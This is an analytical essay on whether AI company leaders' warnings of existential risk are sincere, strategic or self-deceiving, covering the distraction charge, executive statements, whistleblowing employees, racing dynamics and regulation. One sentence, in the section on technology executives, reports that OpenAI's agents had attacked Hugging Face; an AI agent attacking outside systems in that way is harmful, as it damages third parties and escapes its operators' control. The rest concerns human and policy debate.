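AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has published one of the fullest versions of the distraction charge. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a new method. They point to enormous future risks, which "make current risk seem much smaller" and let them present themselves as the only people able to control what they have built.

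Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Commission. In 2021 its documents on AI risk covered proven problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology.

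This is suggestive, but the EU still adopted the Act in 2024, with bans on some uses of AI and strict rules for others, such as hiring. Kayser-Bril also treats the March 2023 letter as part of the companies' strategy, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign it. He doubts that executives ever agreed on a plan and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked. He notes that even nuclear power companies, whose product really can cause catastrophes, have always played the danger down, which also helps the other side. If no industry has profited from exaggerating its own dangers before, the leaders of AI companies may be giving these warnings because they believe them.

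Other critics focus less on the companies' plans than on whose suffering gets noticed. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that the wealthy are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first", which would explain why extinction interests them more than a biased hiring program. In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by asking readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to present problems. Hinton had just left Google and no longer had a product to advertise, but his warnings could still draw attention away from those problems.

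The charge has also been useful to Meta. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta faced complaints about present harms, but rules about catastrophic risk might have restricted its open-weight models.

### Executives as the experts

*Nature*'s editors, quoted by Bristow and colleagues, also complained that fear of extinction had allowed "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists to dominate the conversation". Critics summarise the message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". On this view, Altman gained from his Senate testimony because senators treated the head of an AI company as their guide to AI, even though Congress never created the licensing agency he proposed.

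Talk of danger may also affect how people judge the speaker's claims. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the blogger Om Malik wrote that a *mythos*, in the ancient Greek sense, is a story that a community accepts without checking. He thought the name suited Anthropic because it wanted people to take its account of its own models on trust, and he called the company's manner "authority posing as confessional cosplay".

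A name is weak evidence, but Malik has identified a real problem. Outsiders know about the dangers of an unreleased model mainly from the company's own tests. They would know even less if the company kept quiet, so the problem comes more from secrecy than from the warning. Outside testing would help if the testers were independent enough.

It is also unclear whether warnings about existential risk gave executives their influence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industry leaders have long dominated policy discussions in other fields, such as tobacco and energy, because they have money and power, and that those leaders usually minimised the risks. The signatories of the extinction statement also included many academics and others without the executives' financial interest.

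### Safety techniques and legal duties

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary product or capability work as a contribution to safety. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that safety language can make a harmful system look respectable. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that a technique can protect people and still help a company escape the law.

Yew and Judge take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing networks in 2003. Programmers designed those networks to make copyright law hard to enforce. Wu called this a mechanism of avoidance because it reduces the burden of an existing law. He called lobbying a mechanism of change because it seeks a more convenient law. Yew and Judge think technical safety measures can now serve as both mechanisms.

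Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. Meta promotes end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Meta from reading users' messages, as a matter of privacy and safety. It also spares the company the expense of searching those messages when police or regulators ask for them. Google went further in its comments on the EU's draft AI Act. It wanted developers to prioritize privacy-enhancing techniques, and said this would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or to provide direct access to datasets.

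Frontier developers promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model's dangerous capabilities have crossed some threshold, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough for this purpose. But when governments propose binding rules, developers have also described the science of testing as young. In a 2024 letter about the safety bill SB 1047, Amodei told California that the youth of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies and governments pay for more research on testing, the research makes voluntary promises look scientific, and legislation is delayed. Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that its own voluntary policy on testing and safeguards would not alter current uses of Claude.

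Google sought an exemption for open-source software, and the final AI Act largely granted it. Yew and Judge also count this exemption as a way for companies to escape regulation. Andreessen and LeCun would regard it as protection against a cartel, so the two groups of critics, who both distrust the large companies, want opposite things from a legislature.

Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies adopted them in bad faith. Amodei's argument about immature tests is not obviously wrong either, since a legislature that writes a bad test into law may be stuck with it. The argument would look worse if companies kept making it as the tests improved. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, legally requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which had been a voluntary promise, although they still write the frameworks themselves.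 Much of Yew and Judge's evidence does not concern catastrophe. It gives good reason to be wary when a company offers a technique in place of a rule, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction serve the same purpose.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Most people who make the distraction charge do so in an article or an interview, where they have little room to spell out the steps. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it as a formal argument:

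1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their bills on possible future developments.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

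The conclusion, that such talk does distract, follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues therefore asked of each effect whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter.)

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm, and that some of the money could pay for work on present harms. They concede that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could certainly distract from current harms, but say companies do this in many industries that have no theory of extinction.

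They found little sign that companies steer the conversation towards the future. They cite Google's response when its image generator produced historically absurd pictures in February 2024. Its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, since any company would apologise for a public embarrassment. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained to the American securities regulator that restrictive agreements kept them from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted everybody to talk about danger would be unlikely to silence its staff, though it might want to control who speaks.

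In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk. He has since signed SB 53, which also concerns catastrophic risk, and, in the same season, a law on companion chatbots. These later laws weaken the claim that politicians ignore catastrophic risk, but they don't suggest that one kind of law displaces the other.

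The second premise is that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because a rule about today's systems may also reduce later dangers. They accept some trade-offs. For example, a developer might put its effort into removing biased material from training data, which would do little against an AI system that pursued its own goals. They conclude that the distraction charge is largely unsupported, which seems right about the published arguments. But some distraction could still occur without leaving the kind of evidence they looked for.

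How much distraction would be acceptable depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Anyone who thinks the chance is practically nil will regard any time spent on it as wasted. Price replies that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, it isn't enough for extinction to be improbable. Price admits that this principle could forbid almost anything if somebody imagines a large enough disaster, but answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics of the warnings dispute those estimates, so the disagreement about distraction depends on whether the warnings are true.

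### Three experiments on public concern

Researchers can test the narrower question of whether alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

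Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

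The table shows how far the headlines about catastrophe moved the average rating, in points on each scale.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
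| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only the increase in Study 1 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

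The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. It is the largest change in the table, though still small on a ten-point scale, and after the adjustment it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Taken alone, it would give the critics some support, but it didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

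The measures are limited in an important way because participants could rate both risks highly, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. The participants also read only five headlines, and years of alarming news might affect them differently. Oddly, they rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which may mean that few of them were picturing extinction. Hoes's own conclusion was modest. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

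People who campaign on AI have noticed that talk of extinction struggles to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says that such messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. If this is right, the warnings may attract too little attention to distract the public from worries about jobs.

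### Lawmakers, funders and newsrooms

The more serious version of the charge concerns institutions, which the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

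The critics' best example is the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms. That may be true, but organisers who had been distracted from those harms would say the same.

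Elsewhere, lawmakers seem to have considered both subjects. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but would not rule out a catastrophe.

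In August 2023, a few months after that spring's intense press coverage of existential risk, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to the research institute that Gebru had founded after leaving Google, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. The same month, Ford gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford kept supporting both groups after extinction became a popular subject. But these figures cover only the first months, and either group might have received more if extinction had drawn less attention.

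Newsrooms have their own motive, because stories about the end of the world attract readers, as Bristow and colleagues point out. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often raised existential themes. Researchers would need a longer record to tell whether editors dropped stories about present harms to make room for this coverage or printed more about AI overall.

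*Nature*'s editors also thought that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine would weaken the case for regulation. Governments have retreated from regulating AI since 2025, but mostly for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a swift attack on rules as needless bureaucracy, a complete reversal by the American federal government and growing reluctance in the EU. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, blames the belief that a country must give up safeguards to keep a rival from dominating AI. Company leaders encourage that belief when they describe AI as the key to national power, so the editors were partly right about the effect of emphasizing AI's power. But Sacks, who helped lead the American retreat, dismissed the companies' warnings as fear-mongering. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order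 in January 2025, he removed its provisions on discrimination as well as those on dangerous models.

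## The case that the warnings are sincere

Some leaders of frontier developers warned of AI catastrophe before they had any AI to sell, which counts against the claim that they invented the danger to sell AI or shut out rivals. In February 2015, when Sam Altman ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, he wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine might wipe people out without malice, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands, if it pursued an unrelated goal that needed the same resources.

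In a second post, Altman asked the US and all other governments to regulate AI development. He proposed that developers periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and said that past a certain point they might have to work on computers disconnected from any network. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Dario Amodei.

In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were President Obama, he might spend $100 billion on safety research (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

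There was little money in warning about AI catastrophe at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review of the field for donors, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Altman had taken some of his ideas from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had no AI company. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. It became a bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

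These dates count against the idea that the companies invented the story to promote their models. They are weaker evidence against the view that Altman saw an opportunity early. He was already a professional investor, and his June remark mentioned the end of the world and great companies in the same sentence. In his second post, he also wrote that regulation should "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and asked for generous research funding for groups that complied. By the end of the year he had co-founded a laboratory that considered itself one of the good guys.

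Altman's beliefs in 2015 also can't prove what he believes now, and his public tone became much more optimistic as OpenAI grew. The argument is stronger for Amodei, who was debating these dangers in 2013 and has kept warning about them, though in 2024 he emphasized the benefits more.

### What the largest technology firms say

Late in 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely also tested the idea that fear of extinction serves the AI industry. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had benefited from the AI boom. If the idea were right, Lovely reasoned, their chiefs should be among the people spreading that fear. He collected their public statements and found that only Musk had said outright that AI posed an existential risk.

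Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level general AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, told a reporter that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

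Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and had several Facebook researchers there for support. Zuckerberg did not want legislators to think that companies like his might harm the world. He evidently thought talk of catastrophe was bad for business.

Lovely concluded that the typical chief executive dismisses the risk or plays it down, though his examples are a little more mixed. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question about extinction, and Lovely found no statement from the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Sundar Pichai of Google said humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 extinction statement.

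The survey is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but few of the better critics believe in one. Andreessen and Sacks accuse the frontier companies, whose interests differ from those of their suppliers and rivals. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales, and Meta had its open-weight models to protect. A scare could therefore enrich Anthropic while hurting both. Microsoft is harder for the critics to explain. It had invested billions in OpenAI and would have shared in any gains OpenAI made by frightening people, yet Nadella claimed to be calm.

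By September 2026 Nadella had changed his position and backed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He added that a few companies must not end up controlling oversight. The Indian Express compared his position with those of other technology executives. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wanted enforceable standards and outside testing but was wary of "imposing things on everybody else". Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He said companies already had strong reasons to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same.

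Huang, whom Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) had profiled in July, said that a company should slow down if it thought its own systems were becoming uncontrollable. He still rejected predictions of an apocalypse as poorly grounded in science. (President Trump telephoned him on stage at a conference that month and told the audience over the speakerphone that the whole thing was a hoax.)

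Only one of the three had come to support pacing. Nadella changed his position after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the attack might well have persuaded a chief executive who had honestly been calm in 2023. A critic could still say that Microsoft was joining the cartel. Zuckerberg's refusal is hard to reconcile with the theory that a pact would save every large developer money, since Meta also spends enormous sums on AI. He may have calculated that a slowdown would leave Meta stuck behind the leaders.

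### Scientists outside the companies

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton give much the same warning as Amodei, and neither has an AI company to protect. They have also backed measures that AI companies would not welcome. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously.

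Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorsed the letter. Russell said OpenAI could no longer tell governments, "Trust us, we're the experts and we know what we're doing", according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, went further, telling The Indian Express in September 2026 that it was "an open secret" that the companies' work could kill everyone. He wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. That would shut down the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would be strange to treat his warning as marketing for them. Hinton's favourite remedy, which he described at a conference in Las Vegas in August, is to train AI systems to have something like maternal instincts. He said a mother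 controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. This remedy would not obviously help an established AI company either.

These scientists make it hard to maintain that the fear exists only because somebody profits from it. They are much weaker evidence that the executives are sincere, because a dishonest company could repeat Hinton's warning word for word, and it would gain more by doing so the more respected Hinton is. A few famous names also don't show how many researchers agree with them, since scientists who see no emergency, such as LeCun, have less reason to organise letters.

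### Employees who put money at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to AIWI.

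In the end he lost nothing. After he mentioned his refusal in an online comment, the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in *Vox* on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman said the company would not take back anyone's vested shares. A memo to former employees confirmed this the following week, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry", as NBC Los Angeles reported.

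Kokotajlo could not have known any of that when he refused to sign, so the reversal does not make his choice much less impressive. He doesn't seem to have wanted fame either. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say about OpenAI and was "a bit scared of media attention". But he was willing to pay for the freedom to criticise his employer, not just to warn about AI. He said in June that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, a judgement about the company as well as the technology.

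Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was smaller and harder to measure. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months at Anthropic, where staff must stay six months before any shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The millions that Scott Alexander thinks he gave up were therefore shares he had yet to earn. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a post accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their price.

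Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast a competitor, but expected that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarised his complaint as one of inadequacy: researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think somebody else will go faster if they stop.

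Coxon wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the companies have been understating their leaders' fears, which is the opposite of what the advertising charge claims. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check his account. An employee at one of the leading companies similarly told Lovely that they had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found that the concern was usually genuine. Axios reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and thought they sounded increasingly spooked (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

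Some people suspected that Anthropic had staged the resignation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentioned the possibility of an orchestrated campaign and reasonably called it irrelevant to his argument about policy. It would matter a good deal to whether the warning was sincere, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Attention could also have been a motive. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views, and a reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do. But Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so he at least wasn't using the publicity to get a better job at another AI company.

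Neither resignation shows that the employers are sincere. Kokotajlo and Coxon left because they thought the companies were behaving recklessly, and someone who doubts the companies' sincerity can agree with them. Even the signers of the 2024 letter drew different conclusions about whom to trust. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed it, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic.

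### Hubinger's estimate

Within a day of Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

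This is hard to read as salesmanship, because Hubinger was telling Anthropic's customers, and the investors it was about to approach, that the company could not yet solve the central problem of its own technology. But the 10% figure was his personal estimate and not a company forecast, as The Next Web stressed, and nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from past cases. Many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at practically zero. People who fear AI are also more likely to apply for jobs in alignment, so agreement among Anthropic's safety staff partly reflects who chose to work there.

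Hubinger's candour can also make his employer look worse. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treated Hubinger's admission as a threat. Why someone who believes such a thing would go on building AI is a separate question, and it is harder to answer if the belief is sincere.

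Liron Shapira, a commentator who shares the fear of extinction, had made a related objection a year earlier. He agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but thought the company gained from their worry. He accused it of "tractability washing", by which he meant that treating safety as a problem Anthropic can solve makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, printed the remark beneath his own verdict that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it", which he based on many years of listening to companies' nonsense. That experience gives his verdict some weight, but others can't repeat a test that depends on a reporter's ear for insincerity. Even The American Conservative, which accused Amodei of building a cartel and asked who would benefit, allowed that he might have some benevolent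 intentions.

### How Amodei and Clark answer their accusers

Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). The following month Amodei denied wanting to control the industry and called the charge an "outrageous lie" (Fortune, 2025). He told Big Technology, "I get really angry when someone's like, 'This guy's a doomer.'" His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he already knew the harm that delay could do. He returned to this subject in his September 2026 essay, adding that he had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

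This counters the accusation that he is indifferent to the benefits of AI. It also gives him a personal motive for building it quickly, which is consistent with both a sincere warning and some self-deception.

Amodei's longest reply came in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said that his warnings were feeding the public backlash against data centres and asked him to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Baker also said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn reported that Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

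Amodei answered that his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He objected that people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with regulatory capture and concentrated power, while many people outside that "bubble" see it as a restraint on companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quoted at length a post in which he called the public's dislike of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thought the most accurate criticism was that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and he wished people would make it "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

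A poll taken a month later gives him some support on the backlash. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 Americans in the four days to 20 September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points, so opinion may not have changed at all, even after a fortnight of unusually prominent warnings from the industry. The poll can't rule out that years of earlier warnings helped turn the public against AI.

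Amodei's denials reveal little about whether he is sincere, because a dishonest executive would issue the same ones. Karpf looked instead at what Amodei was prepared to give up. He said Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public.

Clark has been more conciliatory. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the Trump administration in many areas, The Decoder reported. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he saw no use in putting a percentage on the chance of extinction, a different approach from Hubinger's. But he also said that the industry was gambling with enormous risks and had to change course, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale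 gelebileceği mesajı*.

NPR put Sacks's challenge to Clark, asking why Anthropic didn't just slow down if it was so worried. "We have multiple times in our history slowed down," Clark replied. WVIA's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) noted that he did not say what Anthropic had slowed, when or for how long. He argued that companies had to act together because one company's restraint would not relieve the pressure on the others. That is a reasonable answer to Sacks, but listeners had to take the claim about past slowdowns on trust. Clark conceded the general difficulty in the same interview: "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

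## The view that company leaders mean it but follow their interests

Many of the people who most fear an AI catastrophe believe that Amodei and Clark fear one too. They still distrust the companies, because they think a frightened person who stands to gain enormously from building AI will find reasons to keep building it. People who hold this view don't have to assume that anyone is lying, but they do have to explain how someone can sincerely dread a race and stay in it. The leaders may be unable to leave the race, or they may be fooling themselves about their reasons for staying.

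### A race that neither company wants

Game theory shows how company leaders could be stuck. In this example, two companies each choose between racing and holding back. Each cell of the table lists how much company A values the result, then how much company B does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if neither had raced.

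Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees have now signed, says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

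Fear of AI changes the payoffs, but it does not always encourage restraint. Suppose A's leaders think that even a lone racer might kill everybody, and so value winning at 2.5 instead of 4. If B's leaders feel the same, each company will hold back as long as it is confident that the other is doing so, and outside inspectors could provide that confidence. With the original payoffs, inspectors would not be enough, because each company would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back, so only penalties would stop them. But A may also think that B is reckless. It would then value being left behind at less than 1, and the more it feared AI, the more reason it would have to race.

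The game is played once, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can respond to restraint with restraint. It also omits the public, who would suffer most of the harm, and gives each company only two choices. A real company could stop building frontier models, explain why, and use its money and reputation to campaign for a law that binds everyone. Its warning would then be hard to dismiss as marketing. The company would lose most of its revenue, and its investors might replace its leaders, but "we had to race" is not quite true of anyone who has that option. Coxon made a similar choice as an individual when he resigned.

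### How an interest bends a belief

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reach conclusions that suit them while feeling that they have weighed the evidence fairly. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues demonstrated it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same file on a motorcycle accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree on a settlement, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles had affected how they read the evidence, despite the payment for accuracy.

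The stakes in AI are larger than in a classroom. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market. A leader with that much at stake might reason that somebody will build powerful AI, so it had better be somebody careful. A careful company can influence the others only from the frontier, and staying there costs billions, so it needs customers and investors. By this reasoning, releasing a better model than its rivals have contributes to safety. None of these steps is unreasonable, but critics are suspicious because the course they present as safest is also the profitable one.

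The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this charge in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz replied that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz could find no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. That is a serious gap, because someone reasoning from interest would be especially unlikely to notice the danger.

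Knowing about the danger may not protect anyone from it. Quartz noted that Amodei, in his January essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

But motivated reasoning is easy to allege and hard to disprove, and it can equally afflict critics who have investments of their own.

A better approach is to ask what a leader would accept if the competition disappeared. Alexander has asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered every relevant developer. A leader who races only because others do should say yes. Amodei still opposes a pause, citing AI's benefits as well as authoritarian rivals and his belief that AI can be built safely. The game above therefore explains only part of his position, since he wants everyone to go more slowly but also wants the technology.

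### What Altman has said since 2015

Altman's statements have changed much more than Amodei's. In 2015 he warned about machines that he thought were probably decades away, and he called for regulating them. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the head start of American companies, and he wasn't worried that rules would drive the work abroad.

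Altman still sounded alarmed in May 2023, when he proposed AI licensing to the Senate and warned of "significant harm to the world" if the technology went wrong (Associated Press, *ChatGPT chief Sam Altman says AI should be regulated*). By then he also led a company with a popular product, and he told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

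Then the warnings faded. In an interview that November, Altman said he didn't think humanity would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, did not mention extinction, and the only specific drawback he named was upheaval in the labour market.

In May 2025 Sam Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He now said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. Asked whether a federal agency should set standards, he said he didn't think they were needed. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

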